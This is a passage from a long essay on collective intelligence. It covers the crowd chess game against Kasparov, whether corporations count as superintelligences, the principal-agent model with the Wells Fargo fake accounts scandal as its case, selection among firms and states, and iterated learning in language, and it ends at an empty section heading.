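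The disagreement may partly be due to the choice of tasks. *High-performing teams* summarises a review by Graf-Drasch and colleagues, which found a single factor only on well-structured tasks such as logic puzzles. On tasks that called for planning, creativity or settling a conflict, a group could be good at one and poor at another. Company boards mostly face tasks like these.

Even if *c* is real, a high score does not make a group superhuman, because Woolley and her colleagues compared groups only with other groups. Their results do suggest that similar people can achieve more or less depending on how they work together.

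### Fifty thousand people against one

In June 1999 Garry Kasparov, the highest-rated chess player in the world, began an internet game against a team that anyone could join. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part, choosing each move by plurality vote. Four young experts published recommendations, and the crowd also had a discussion forum and chess computers. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves.

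The crowd gave Garry Kasparov a difficult game. Anatoly Karpov, another former world champion, had easily beaten an internet crowd in 1996, but this one was better organised. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old adviser, kept a growing record of possible continuations and the objections people had found to each. Stronger players, including a grandmaster in St Petersburg, began sending her their ideas. On the tenth move the crowd played her suggestion, which had never appeared in a recorded game, and it followed her advice on every move until the fiftieth. Later computer analysis showed that the position at that point was a draw.

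The decisive mistake came on move 54. The other three advisers recommended moves that would have kept the draw, but the crowd followed Krush, whose suggestion lost. The voters couldn't tell that the other advisers were right, and they had good reason to trust Krush because her earlier advice had served them well. In the terms of the jury theorem, thousands of voters were copying one signal.

One game is weak evidence, and this one was not quite fair. Kasparov later admitted reading the crowd's forum, and he sometimes consulted two other players. Still, the crowd played far better than most of its members could have, largely by channelling everyone's work through one person.

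### The argument that corporations are not superintelligences

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the Kasparov game in *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry on Arbital, a website he helped to create. He asks the reader to imagine a company the size of Microsoft trying to beat the world champion at Go in 2010. The company would lose, because it would not play much better than its strongest player. But Boeing can design a far better airliner than any of its engineers could alone, because thousands of people can work on different parts of an aircraft at once.

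Yudkowsky thinks business strategy is more like Go than aircraft design, and that companies are usually "strategically dumber than their smartest employee". His test is whether an outsider can see a better way for the company to reach its goals. A comment on the AI Impacts article applies the same test to chess programs. A grandmaster who sees a modern program make a strange move should assume the move is good, but nobody should assume this about a company's strange decisions. Share prices often jump when a firm dismisses its chief executive or drops a policy that many investors had thought foolish for years.

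He adds that companies rarely try to think better. Few run internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will ship on time, perhaps because the results embarrass overconfident managers. A company can also do little to improve its employees' basic abilities. When it tries to improve its thinking, it tends to produce more rules and paperwork.

This is a strong argument against calling corporations superintelligences without qualification, but the test is demanding. A reply to the AI Impacts comment points out that being hard to outwit is relative. A firm whose blunders are obvious to rival firms may still be hard for one person to outwit. For instance, someone disputing a rejected insurance claim is unlikely to find an argument that the company's lawyers have not met before.

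Another reply is that Yudkowsky underestimates organisation. A reader of the AISafety.info article distinguishes organised minds from minds that merely work side by side, and sees no reason why a clever enough organisation of ordinary people couldn't achieve depth, or even speed. The reader is right about depth, at least in principle. Given enough time, people with pencils and paper can carry out any computation that a machine can. An enormous office of clerks could therefore simulate a mind much cleverer than any clerk, and none of them would need to understand its thoughts. But the office might need centuries to finish one thought, so the argument does not apply to speed. No real organisation works like this. Boeing is good evidence only that organisation can produce a breadth of ability that no member has.

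The LessWrong post *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* counts an organisation's computers as part of the organisation. Luke Muehlhauser had objected that organisations are less versatile than people and that skulls limit the size of their members' brains. The post replies that an organisation needs only the skills relevant to its goals and can buy warehouses full of computers. Both points are fair, but if the depth of thought comes from the computers, the organisation is no longer an example of what people can achieve by combining their minds.

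### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann conjectured where a certain function equals zero. If true, the conjecture would tightly limit how irregularly the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. It became perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, so its history is an unusually long record of what a collective can do with a task that is hard to divide.

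Mathematicians made progress wherever they could divide the work. They proved many theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then...", and used computers to check trillions of the zeros, finding all of them where Riemann predicted. Checking zeros is ideal work for a collective because one team can take the first trillion and another the second. But there are infinitely many zeros, so checking them one by one can't prove the hypothesis.

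On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Claude, the company's AI model, had helped to find (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof was in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The communities around Lean and Mathlib, its mathematics library, report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) that they certified the proof as correct the next day, after several independent checks. Alpöge had guided the approach, but he said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

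This supports Yudkowsky's side. In 167 years the collective did not find a proof, despite its size, endurance and many brilliant members. But most mathematicians worked on other things, because years spent on a failed attempt can ruin a career, and nobody organised the profession around this problem. People might also have found a proof eventually. Fermat's Last Theorem went unproved for more than 350 years before Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, after years of mostly solitary work that relied on many other people's results.

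The proof is less clearly a case of quality superintelligence. Claude had learned from far more mathematics than anyone could read, and it works quickly without tiring, so breadth and speed might account for its success. The first version of the proof ran to 17 million lines, which would take a person writing a thousand lines a day more than 46 years. But a version posted five days later has only 76,000 lines, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein (November 2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed it with separate computer checks. A person could write that version in eleven weeks at the same rate, which suggests that the obstacle for mathematicians was knowing what to write, not the labour of writing it out.

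Studying the shorter version will provide better evidence. If its main ideas are known ones that nobody had thought to combine, a fast and very well-read mind of roughly human depth could have found the combination. If experts can follow every step but cannot see how anyone would have thought of it, the case for a difference in quality will be much stronger.

Bostrom also distinguishes what a system can do directly from what it can do by first building something else. He argues that each of the three kinds of superintelligence could eventually create the others, so they all have the same indirect reach. Something like this happened with the Riemann hypothesis. Generations of mathematicians wrote the work that Claude learned from, and engineers built Claude and Lean. Together they made a machine that could help one of them do what mathematicians had failed to do directly.

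## How firms and states come to pursue goals their members do not share

Knowing an organisation's abilities is not enough to predict its goals. A firm or state can come to pursue a goal that none of its members value for its own sake in at least two ways. Its members may reward one another for pursuing the goal, or organisations that pursue it may outlast those that do not.

### Paying people for part of their job

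Economists study rewards through the principal-agent problem. An agent is someone who acts for somebody else, the principal, as an employee does for an employer. The principal wants the agent to work hard but can see only the results, which depend partly on luck. A shop assistant may have sold little out of laziness, or because a nearby factory has closed.

Paying by results gives the assistant a reason to try, but it also makes the assistant's income depend on luck. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, gives the best compromise for a job with a single task. If the employee receives a fixed wage plus a share α of the value produced, the best share is

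α = 1 / (1 + rσ²c″).

Here r is how much the employee dislikes risk, σ² is how much luck affects the results, and c″ is how quickly extra effort becomes more burdensome. If luck plays no part, σ² is zero and the employee should keep the full value of any extra output. If rσ²c″ equals 1, the best share is one half.

By this formula, employees whose output is easy to measure should earn large commissions, but many of them earn a fixed wage. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) explained this by pointing out that most jobs include several tasks. A teacher can drill pupils in basic skills or encourage them to think for themselves, but standardised tests measure only the basic skills. If a school pays teachers for test scores, they have a reason to stop encouraging pupils to think for themselves.

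When an employer can measure one task but not the other, the best commission on the measured task is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)].

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the employee does more of it. C₁₂ measures how much more burdensome one task becomes as the employee puts more effort into the other. If the tasks compete for the employee's energy, C₁₂ is positive and the best commission falls.

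Suppose a bank clerk can put effort into selling accounts, e₁, and into giving customers honest advice, e₂. The bank can count accounts exactly, so σ₁² is zero, but it cannot measure advice at all. A unit of selling is worth 3 to the bank and a unit of advice is worth 6. The clerk's personal cost of working is

C = ½e₁² + ½e₂² + ½e₁e₂ − 3e₁ − 3e₂.

The squared terms make each task more tiring the more of it the clerk does, and the term ½e₁e₂ makes extra work on one task more tiring when the clerk does more of the other. The last two terms mean the clerk is happy to do some of both for a fixed wage. The clerk will increase effort on each task until the added strain of doing a little more equals the added pay, so e₁ + ½e₂ − 3 = α₁ and e₂ + ½e₁ − 3 = 0.

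| Commission per unit of selling | Effort on selling | Effort on advice | Value to the bank, before pay | Clerk's personal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 18 | −6 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 1 | 18 | −4.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 18 | 0 |

If the bank pays a commission of 3, the full value of a sale to the bank, the clerk triples the effort spent on selling and stops giving honest advice. The bank is no better off, and the clerk no longer enjoys the job. The formula likewise gives a best commission of 3 − 6 × ½ = 0. If advice were worth only 2 to the bank, the best commission would be 3 − 2 × ½ = 2, and the bank should accept some neglect of its customers.

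A bank that pays the commission of 3 will seem to an outsider to want accounts. But its owners want value and its clerks want pay, and both care about the number of accounts only as a means to those ends.

Commissions do more damage when an employee can move attention freely between tasks. If effort is equally burdensome on every task, any commission, however small, will draw all of the employee's effort to the measured task. Holmström and Milgrom use this to explain why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time. The builder could earn it by neglecting courtesy and attention to detail, which are hard to write into a contract.

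Employers can also protect the unmeasured task by giving it to a different person or forbidding the activities that compete with it. Holmström argues that many bureaucratic rules exist for this reason, and that people who complain about them often don't see the incentive problem the rules solve.

### Two million accounts at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, wanted to lead the industry in cross-selling, or selling more products to existing customers. It set sales goals, paid bonuses for meeting them and checked its branch managers' figures every day. As the goals rose, thousands of employees met them by opening accounts customers had not requested.

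The *Consent Order* (2016) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator, includes Wells Fargo's own estimates of the misconduct. The bank estimated that between May 2011 and July 2015 its employees opened 1,534,280 deposit accounts and applied for 565,443 credit cards that customers may not have authorised. It dismissed roughly 5,300 people for such practices, and agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

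As a safeguard, some bonuses required a new account to have money in it. Employees got round this by moving money from a customer's real account into the unauthorised one for long enough to earn the credit, a practice the CFPB calls "simulated funding".

In the numerical case above, the clerk neglects advice to sell real accounts. Holmström applies another version of the model to Wells Fargo. The bank values only genuine selling, e₁, but it measures e₁ + e₂, where e₂ is faking. An employee may find faking distasteful, but if the bonus is large enough, they will do some of both, and the bank will pay the same for each.

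The fake accounts earned the bank little in fees. About 85,000 of the deposit accounts incurred some $2 million, and about 14,000 of the card accounts incurred $403,145. That averages about $1.14 for each of the 2.1 million accounts. The CFPB (2016) listed penalties of $185 million, some 77 times the fees. In 2020 the bank agreed to pay another $3 billion over pressure on employees, which lasted from 2002 to 2016 according to the FDIC OIG's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion* (2020).

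Wells Fargo earned little from the fake accounts themselves, so they do not quite fit the federal prosecutor Nick Hanna's statement that the bank had "traded its hard-earned reputation for short-term profits" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2020). An observer could have predicted them by assuming that the bank was pursuing more accounts in the easiest way available, but not by assuming that it was pursuing profit.

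The scandal shows how a target can come to control the work of thousands of people who do not care about it, but it is weaker evidence that the goal belonged to nobody. Executives chose the targets, and impressive sales figures made those executives look successful. The Justice Department found that the bank's leaders knew about the misconduct and did not stop it, and the case does not show that they were unable to.

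### Which firms survive

Managers can choose their firm's targets, but they cannot run it at a loss forever. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, used this fact to defend economics against evidence that challenged its assumption that firms maximise profit. Levallois (2008), in *One Analogy Can Hide Another*, recounts that Robert Hall and Charles Hitch found businessmen setting prices by a rule of thumb based on full costs instead. Alchian went further than these critics. He argued that managers could not follow an instruction to "maximise profit", because nobody can know which action will earn the most in an uncertain world.

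Alchian thought economists could still make predictions because the market selects among firms. He imagines thousands of travellers setting out from Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. Before long, the only cars still moving are on that road, and their drivers look as though they had planned well. If someone moves the petrol to another road, the pattern of traffic will change even though no driver changes course.

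The same reasoning applies to wages. Suppose wages rise and every employer tells a researcher that this made no difference to how many workers they hire. Firms that happen to use less labour will have lower costs than their competitors and a better chance of surviving. After some years the average firm will use less labour, as it would if employers had deliberately cut back in response to the higher wages.

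Alchian argued that firms need "positive profits, not maximum profits" to survive. He compared competition to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everyone is loafing. Selection can only favour methods that firms have tried, so if no firm has tried the most profitable method, all the survivors will be using something worse. People often remember his argument as a proof that surviving firms behave like profit maximisers whatever their managers intend, but he claimed less than this.

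Alchian also warned that a firm's long survival does not prove its merit. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss a coin every second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops once both players have won the same number of tosses. Chance alone would keep about a hundred pairs playing after ten years and, if the players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen pairs after a thousand years.

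Alchian had no survival data, but *The Mortality of Companies* (2015), by Madeleine Daepp and colleagues, covers more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009. About half of any group disappeared within roughly a decade, whatever their industry. At that rate, about one in 32 would last fifty years and one in a thousand would last a century, even with no special merit.

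Daepp and her colleagues also found that a company's risk of disappearing hardly changed with age. This suggests that companies lose advantages about as fast as they gain them, because if some were permanently better adapted than others, the weak ones would disappear first and the remaining companies would be safer. However, the study also counted mergers and takeovers as disappearances, and these aren't always failures, since a company may attract a buyer by doing well.

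Selection is easier to see among new businesses. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, about a fifth of new American establishments close in their first year and about half close within five years. About a third are still open after ten years, so between years five and ten only seven or eight per cent of the survivors close each year. The weakest seem to close early, although the remaining owners may also have learned from experience.

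Even so, wide differences in productivity persist under competition. In *What Determines Productivity?* (2011), Chad Syverson reports that within a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant near the top makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one near the bottom. If competition forced every survivor to maximise, the less productive plant would have improved or closed.

### Promotion inside firms, competition between them

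Selection also operates inside organisations, through promotion and imitation, and it can favour the opposite of what competition between organisations favours. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, applies an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, to this conflict. In its simplest form it reads

w̄Δπ̄ = Cov(wᵍ, πᵍ) + E[Cov(wᵢᵍ, πᵢᵍ)].

Here π is some trait, w is the number of successors its bearer leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. Δπ̄ is the change in the trait's average. The first term on the right is the effect of some groups growing more than others, and the second is the average effect of competition within groups.

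Two hypothetical banks have ten managers each. Five managers at the first bank fake accounts, and none at the second do. The first bank promotes people for their sales figures, so people who fake accounts rise more easily. It also loses customers and shrinks to eight managers, six of whom fake accounts, while the honest bank grows to twelve. The share of all managers who fake accounts has risen from 25% to 30%. Competition between the banks lowered it by 5 percentage points, but promotion within the first bank raised it by 10.

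If the scandal had shrunk the first bank to four managers, only three of the twenty would still be faking, and honesty would have spread. Competition between firms therefore corrects a bad internal goal only if it is fast and strong enough, and Wells Fargo's sales practices lasted about fourteen years.

### Corporations as artificial creatures

In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012), the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers concludes that corporations are already intelligent agents. He starts from the definition in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, which says an agent is anything that can be viewed as perceiving its surroundings through sensors and acting on them. A corporation receives information, owns property, signs contracts and makes plans. It keeps some of its knowledge in databases and memos, but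 most in the minds and skills of its staff. It reasons through business processes, in which people check a proposal against the corporation's goals before anyone acts on it.

Kuipers accepts that a tiny company is no different from its owner, but argues that a large one can be a separate agent, citing Apple's removal of its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. He grants that this was a political struggle among senior managers, but compares it to signals competing in a brain until one wins. He argues that a company's directors, executives and founders hold one another in check, so none of them can easily change its priorities.

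The textbook definition of an agent is too broad to show much about firms. A thermostat also meets it, because it senses the temperature and switches on the heating. The Apple case shows that no single person is the company, but people can outvote a colleague without forming a new agent. Kuipers's description of how proposals are checked against company goals supports his view better, because an observer could use it to predict decisions without knowing who will make them.

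Kuipers writes that corporations naturally develop a drive to survive because they live in "a world of Darwinian selection". He adds that increasing shareholder value usually means increasing the assets that the corporation itself controls. If shareholders took out all that value, the corporation might not survive, so one of its goals is to persuade them to leave it in.

*The UFAI among us*, a LessWrong post whose title uses the abbreviation for "unfriendly AI", gives the example of Joe, an Apple employee who wants more money for himself. If Apple had adopted his goal, it would act to make him richer, but it acts as if it wanted money for Apple. One commenter replied that Apple's money belongs to its shareholders, who chose the goal when they invested. Another cited the pay of American executives as a sign that some people in Joe's position do get their way.

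The commenters' explanation is simpler than one based on a survival drive, at least for a company whose owners want profit. Selection helps explain the company's behaviour only if that behaviour would persist after the owners' wishes changed. Selection also requires inheritance, and companies pass on their habits loosely. Alchian suggested that imitation takes the place of heredity, as firms copy whatever successful rivals seem to have in common. They may copy the wrong things, and he thought some innovations began as failed attempts at imitation.

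The law also does not force companies to put profit first in everything. Kuipers reviews the American cases and concludes that directors may consider employees, customers and the environment if they can justify this as serving shareholders in the long run. But in 2010 a Delaware court ruled against the founders of Craigslist, the classified-advertising website, who had protected its culture at the expense of a shareholder, eBay. Craigslist was successful although its owners had not tried to maximize profit, and the pressure to do so came from a lawsuit rather than the threat of bankruptcy.

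### War and the making of states

Bankruptcy rarely ends a state, but other states can conquer it. The sociologist Charles Tilly made this threat central to his account of Europe, which he summed up in 1975 as "war made the state, and the state made war". He counted some five hundred more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about twenty-five in 1900.

*War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (Tilly, 1985) describes how war led rulers to build states. A ruler who wanted to defeat a rival needed money to pay soldiers. To raise it, the ruler had to find out who owned what, send collectors and suppress local lords who might resist. Merchants and landowners who cooperated received protection from their own enemies. All this required clerks, courts and records, which remained after the war and made the next one easier to pay for. Rulers who could not keep up with their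 rivals lost their territory to them.

In seventeenth-century Brandenburg-Prussia, the office that supplied the army went on to collect taxes and supervise much of the economy. Prussia was poor relative to its ambitions, so it needed a larger apparatus than a richer state would to raise the same revenue. Tilly argues that the rulers who did these things were trying to win wars and stay in power, not to build national states, and that the modern state was a by-product.

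Tilly compares the process to a protection racket, in which a gangster charges shopkeepers for safety from a danger he helps create. Peasants who paid for a war against a neighbouring king might have had no quarrel with him. The comparison is unfair to rulers whose subjects faced a real threat from abroad, and rulers also had to bargain with the people who supplied the taxes and soldiers. But the comparison helps explain how raising revenue could become a permanent aim of governments whose subjects mostly wanted to keep their money.

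European history does not perfectly fit Tilly's account, which suggests that war steadily eliminated weak states. In *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2017), the political scientist Scott Abramson used yearly data on European states from 1100 to 1790 and found that small ones thrived throughout. Abramson gives more weight to economic growth, which let rich towns defend their independence.

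### A simulated three thousand years

Peter Turchin and colleagues tested a similar idea on a larger scale in *War, Space, and the Evolution of Old World Complex Societies* (2013). They divided Africa and Eurasia into squares 100 kilometres across and simulated the period from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. Every square with farming began as an independent society.

In the simulation, each society could have "ultrasocial" traits, meaning institutions and norms that help large numbers of strangers cooperate, such as a bureaucracy or a shared religion. These traits were a burden to maintain, so societies tended to lose them unless war kept them in place. Societies attacked their neighbours, and those with more ultrasocial traits were more likely to win. The winner took over the loser's land and sometimes imposed its own traits there. Large states could also break up, but ultrasocial traits made this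 less likely.

In the simulation, war was fiercer where military technology was more advanced. This technology first appeared along the edge of the Eurasian steppe, where nomads fought on horseback, and spread from there. Mountains made societies harder to conquer.

Turchin and his colleagues then compared where large states appeared in the simulation with where they appeared in history. The model explained 65% of the variation in the historical data. When they removed the spread of military technology from the model, it explained only 16%.

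The societies in the simulation have no goals, including building an empire, and they attack without a plan. The institutions that hold large states together spread because societies without them disappear. Alchian's argument about the Chicago roads is the same, except that the supply of petrol, rather than war, determines who continues.

The fit is impressive for such a simple model, but it does not show that war was the cause. The researchers chose where to introduce the military technology, and the lands near the steppe differed from other places in more ways than their use of cavalry. Russell Thomas (2014) questioned in a letter to the same journal whether horse-related technology really explained the pattern. The model's traits are also too abstract to show which institutions mattered, since a "bureaucracy" in the simulation is a digit that is either present or absent.

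James Madge and colleagues rebuilt the model in *Assessing Simulations of Imperial Dynamics and Conflict in the Ancient World* (2019). Its large states tended to appear where historical populations were dense, and its wars partly matched the record of European conflict, but it did not reproduce the shapes of individual states. The results became much worse when the researchers made societies prefer weaker targets. Real rulers look for weak neighbours, so a model that works only when societies attack at random may match the record without capturing what caused it.

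Conquest also now does much less to determine which states survive. In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal counted 66 states that died between 1816 and 2000. Most died violently, but hardly any of these violent deaths came after 1945. A modern finance ministry may still seek revenue as if the state's existence depended on it, but habits, laws and careers inside the government now explain this better than fear of annexation does.

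### Whether firms maximise anything

Organisations are less single-minded than all this suggests. Herbert Simon called settling for a good-enough option "satisficing". A firm that satisfices might aim for a 10% return and look for improvements only when it falls short, while a maximiser would keep looking even after reaching 20%.

Firms are also divided. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March describe a firm as a coalition whose members want different things. A sales department wants plenty of stock so that customers don't have to wait, while a finance department wants little because stock ties up money. The firm often attends to one demand one month and the other the next, without resolving the conflict. It lets costs rise in good years and cuts them when profits fall.

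As a 23-year-old planner at Ahlstrom, a Finnish conglomerate with 20 to 30 factories, Holmström had to collect data for a huge mathematical model that would help headquarters allocate investment. People at the factories wanted to know what figures to give him so that their own plans would get the money. Headquarters depended on information from people whose aims differed from its own. Holmström concluded that the project was misguided and suggested small models that each factory could use for itself.

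LaCroix and Bengio (2020) argue in *Learning from Learning Machines* that large firms do maximise profit. If a profit-maximising corporation could earn more after a government removed some of the laws that constrain it, they reason, it must already have been operating at the limit of at least one law. They see lobbying against regulations as strong evidence that this is usually the case, and warn that when firms operate at the limits of the law, a small error in drafting the rules can lead to real harm.

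Lobbying shows that a particular law costs a firm money. It doesn't show that the firm is doing everything else it could to make more, since a satisficing firm might also lobby after a bad year. The argument is more convincing for a firm with a narrow target and strong rewards for meeting it. Wells Fargo's employees used simulated funding to satisfy the bonus rules, and went well beyond what the law allowed, to meet a target only loosely connected to profit.

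Most firms and states are therefore better described as having to keep certain quantities above a minimum, such as cash for a firm and revenue for a state, than as maximisers. They become much more predictable as they approach that minimum. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, draw a similar lesson from Alchian. They argue that firms cannot act as rational maximisers, but that economists can still make useful predictions because markets "adopt" the firms that fit best. If anything optimises here, it is the market as a whole, and the spread of productivity within industries suggests that it does so slowly.

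Organisations can pursue ends their members do not share. A sales target can direct thousands of people who would each prefer a different one, and selection can spread an institution that nobody planned. It does not follow that nobody could have done otherwise. In Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath*, the landowners' men say that the bank will die without constant profits. But Wells Fargo abolished its product sales goals in 2016 and still made $19.5 billion in 2019.

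## How language is shaped by being learned and used

Nobody set a goal for English, whereas Wells Fargo's managers could abolish the bank's sales goals because managers had set them. A language has no members, offices or decisions, so if it optimises anything, it must do so through what survives, as the roads from Chicago sorted the travellers in Alchian's example.

*How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty* lists three properties that help a word or construction spread: being easy to learn, easy to produce and useful for communication. Speakers can change a language without meaning to. For example, a teenager might shorten a word just to save effort or sound like her friends. The linguist Rudi Keller calls language change an invisible-hand process, meaning that it is the unintended result of many intentional acts.

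### Learning from someone who learned the same way

Linguists call the central mechanism iterated learning. It has four steps:

1. A learner hears part of a language, never all of it.
2. The learner works out general rules that fit what they have heard.
3. When the learner speaks, they use the forms they remember and apply the rules to everything else.
4. The next learner hears part of what this one says, and the process repeats.

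English past tenses show how learning shapes a language. A child who has never heard "wrung" will probably say "wringed", because children can apply the "-ed" rule to verbs whose past tense they haven't heard. The rule can't produce "wrung", so that form survives only if children hear it.

Suppose each learner in a chain hears 1,000 past-tense verbs and keeps any irregular form that turns up at least once. If a form makes up one in a thousand of the verbs people use, each learner has a 37% chance of missing it (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and it has only about a 1% chance of surviving ten learners. A form that makes up one in a hundred will almost certainly survive. Real children hear far more verbs and learn from many people, so forms disappear much more slowly, but English irregular verbs do tend to be common ones, such as "go", "have" and "say".

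Which features of a language survive also depends on what learners expect. In 2007 Griffiths and Kalish proved that a language passed down a long enough chain of idealised learners ends up reflecting the learners' prior expectations, whatever it was like at the start. The learners in their proof use the rules of probability to combine what they hear with what they already expect.

### Ten students and an alien language

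In *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008) tried this with real people. They asked 80 students to learn an "alien" language of written labels for 27 pictures. Each picture showed a black, blue or red square, circle or triangle that moved horizontally, bounced or spiralled. Each chain started with labels that were random strings of two to four syllables, so similar pictures did not have similar names.

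The first student in a chain studied 14 of the pictures with their labels and then had to label all 27. The next student studied a new random selection of 14 pictures with the labels the first student had given them, and the researchers continued this way for ten students. None of the students guessed that they were passing a language on. Many did not notice that the test included pictures they had never seen, so they could hardly have designed the language deliberately.

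The researchers measured how badly each student reproduced the previous student's language. This transmission error is

E(i) = (1/|M|) Σ LD(sᵢᵐ, sᵢ₋₁ᵐ), summed over every picture m.

M is the set of pictures, |M| is its size, and sᵢᵐ is the label student i gave to picture m. LD is the number of letters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one label into the other, scaled for length so that 0 means identical and 1 means completely different. The labels "tupin" and "tupim" from the experiment differ in one letter out of five, so their distance is 0.2.

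They also measured structure, the extent to which similar pictures had similar labels. For every pair of pictures, they correlated the distance between the labels with the number of features (shape, colour and motion) on which the pictures differed. They then shuffled the labels among the pictures 1,000 times and calculated how many standard deviations the real correlation was above the average for the shuffled languages.

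In four of the chains, students could use the same label for several pictures, and they soon did. One chain ended with "tuge" for everything that moved horizontally, "poi" for everything that spiralled, and a separate word for each bouncing shape. Because these rules covered every picture, some students reproduced their predecessor's language perfectly after studying only half of it. Another chain ended with two words for all 27 pictures.

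In the other four chains, the researchers secretly filtered out ambiguity. If a student had given several pictures the same label, the next student studied only one of those pictures. These chains developed labels made up of parts. In one ninth-generation language, every label except "renana", for a bouncing red circle, combined a piece for colour, a piece for shape and a piece for motion.

| | Ambiguity allowed | Ambiguity filtered out |
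|---|---|---|
| Different labels at the start | 27 | 27 |
| Different labels at the end, in each chain | 2, 4, 5, 4 | 16, 12, 12, 23 |
| Average fall in transmission error | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Average rise in structure, in standard deviations | 5.6 | 6.8 |

The experiment had only eight chains, and all the students already spoke languages that build words from parts. Kirby and his colleagues answer that the students' languages can't explain why the two sets of chains turned out so differently, since the students in both had the same task. The filter is a more serious limitation, because the researchers chose how strict it was. It stood in for a listener who needs to know which picture the speaker means. The result shows that selection can produce a grammar nobody planned, but not how strong the pressure is in ordinary conversation.

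### Colour words and the best available trade-off

Real languages have had much longer to adapt than ten students allow, and colour words give researchers a way to measure the outcome. A language with a single word for all colours would be easy to learn but wouldn't help someone asking for the red cup. Having a separate word for each shade would make a language precise but very hard to remember. The psychologists and linguists Terry Regier, Charles Kemp and Paul Kay argued that languages strike a good balance between simplicity and precision.

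Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, tested this on the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named 330 colour chips. They added similar data for American English. The information bottleneck is a general method for compressing something while keeping the information that matters. As Imel and Zaslavsky (2026) write it in *On convexity and efficiency in semantic systems*, the best naming system is the one that minimises

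F_β[q] = I_q(M; W) − β I_q(W; U).

The symbols mean the following:

- U is the colour that the speaker wants to communicate.
- M is the speaker's mental image of it. The image is slightly blurred, so the model treats it as a spread of probability over similar colours.
- W is the word the speaker uses.
- q is the naming system, which gives the probability that a speaker with a certain mental image will choose a certain word.
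- I_q(M; W) is the system's complexity, the number of bits of information that the word carries about the mental image.
- I_q(W; U) is its accuracy, the number of bits that the word carries about the colour itself.
- β is how much accuracy matters compared with simplicity.

Two equally common words that never overlap have a complexity of 1 bit, and four such words have a complexity of 2 bits. If β is below 1, the best system has only one word. As β rises above 1, the best system gains words until every chip has its own. This gradual growth depends on the blur in how speakers picture colours. Without it, complexity and accuracy would be the same number, and the best system would have either one word or as many as possible.

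A language's distance from the optimum is

ε = min_β (F_β[q] − F*_β)/β,

where F*_β is the lowest value that any naming system could reach for that β. Zaslavsky and her colleagues found an average distance of 0.18. When they judged the same languages by an earlier standard from Regier, Kemp and Kay, which measures complexity by counting colour terms, the average was 0.70. Changing β alone reproduced much of the variation between languages. The optimal systems also had soft boundaries and left large areas of colour without a consistent name, as the team reported in *Information-theoretic efficiency and semantic variation* (2018), and real languages do the same.

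The calculation requires an estimate of how often people want to talk about each colour, which the researchers derived from the naming data. This could have made the theory appear to fit better than it does, but they also tested the theory on languages they had left out of the estimate.

Being close to the optimum is also less remarkable than it sounds. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) generated 800 artificial colour naming systems by picking colours at random and letting each word cover the shades around one of them. These systems tended to be more efficient than those of the real languages, and 38% did not closely resemble the system of any real language in the survey.

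Still, efficiency does rule out many possible colour-naming systems. Imel and Zaslavsky compared it with a rival principle, convexity, which requires a category that includes two shades to include every shade between them. They shifted each real system along the range of hues, which keeps the pattern of categories but moves it to different colours. Efficiency separated the real systems from the shifted ones better than convexity did. They also built nearly a million convex systems and found that many were highly inefficient.

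Carlsson and his colleagues then looked for a process that would favour the human-like systems. They used pairs of small neural networks, a speaker and a listener. Each speaker learned colour names from the speaker in the previous pair, then played a game in which its listener guessed colours from names. After many generations the names were efficient and closer to human ones than the random systems were. Learning without the game, or the game without new learners, worked less well. The 2008 experiment is consistent with this, since its chains produced rich languages only when learning was combined with a substitute for communication.

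The formula does not fix the value of β. *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning*, which repeats the analysis, finds that real languages cluster at the simpler end of the efficient range. Researchers have suggested that industrialisation and what people need to talk about may explain this. If they are right, even the balance a language strikes comes from its speakers' circumstances rather than from any preference of the language itself.

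### Adapted to the brain, like a symbiont

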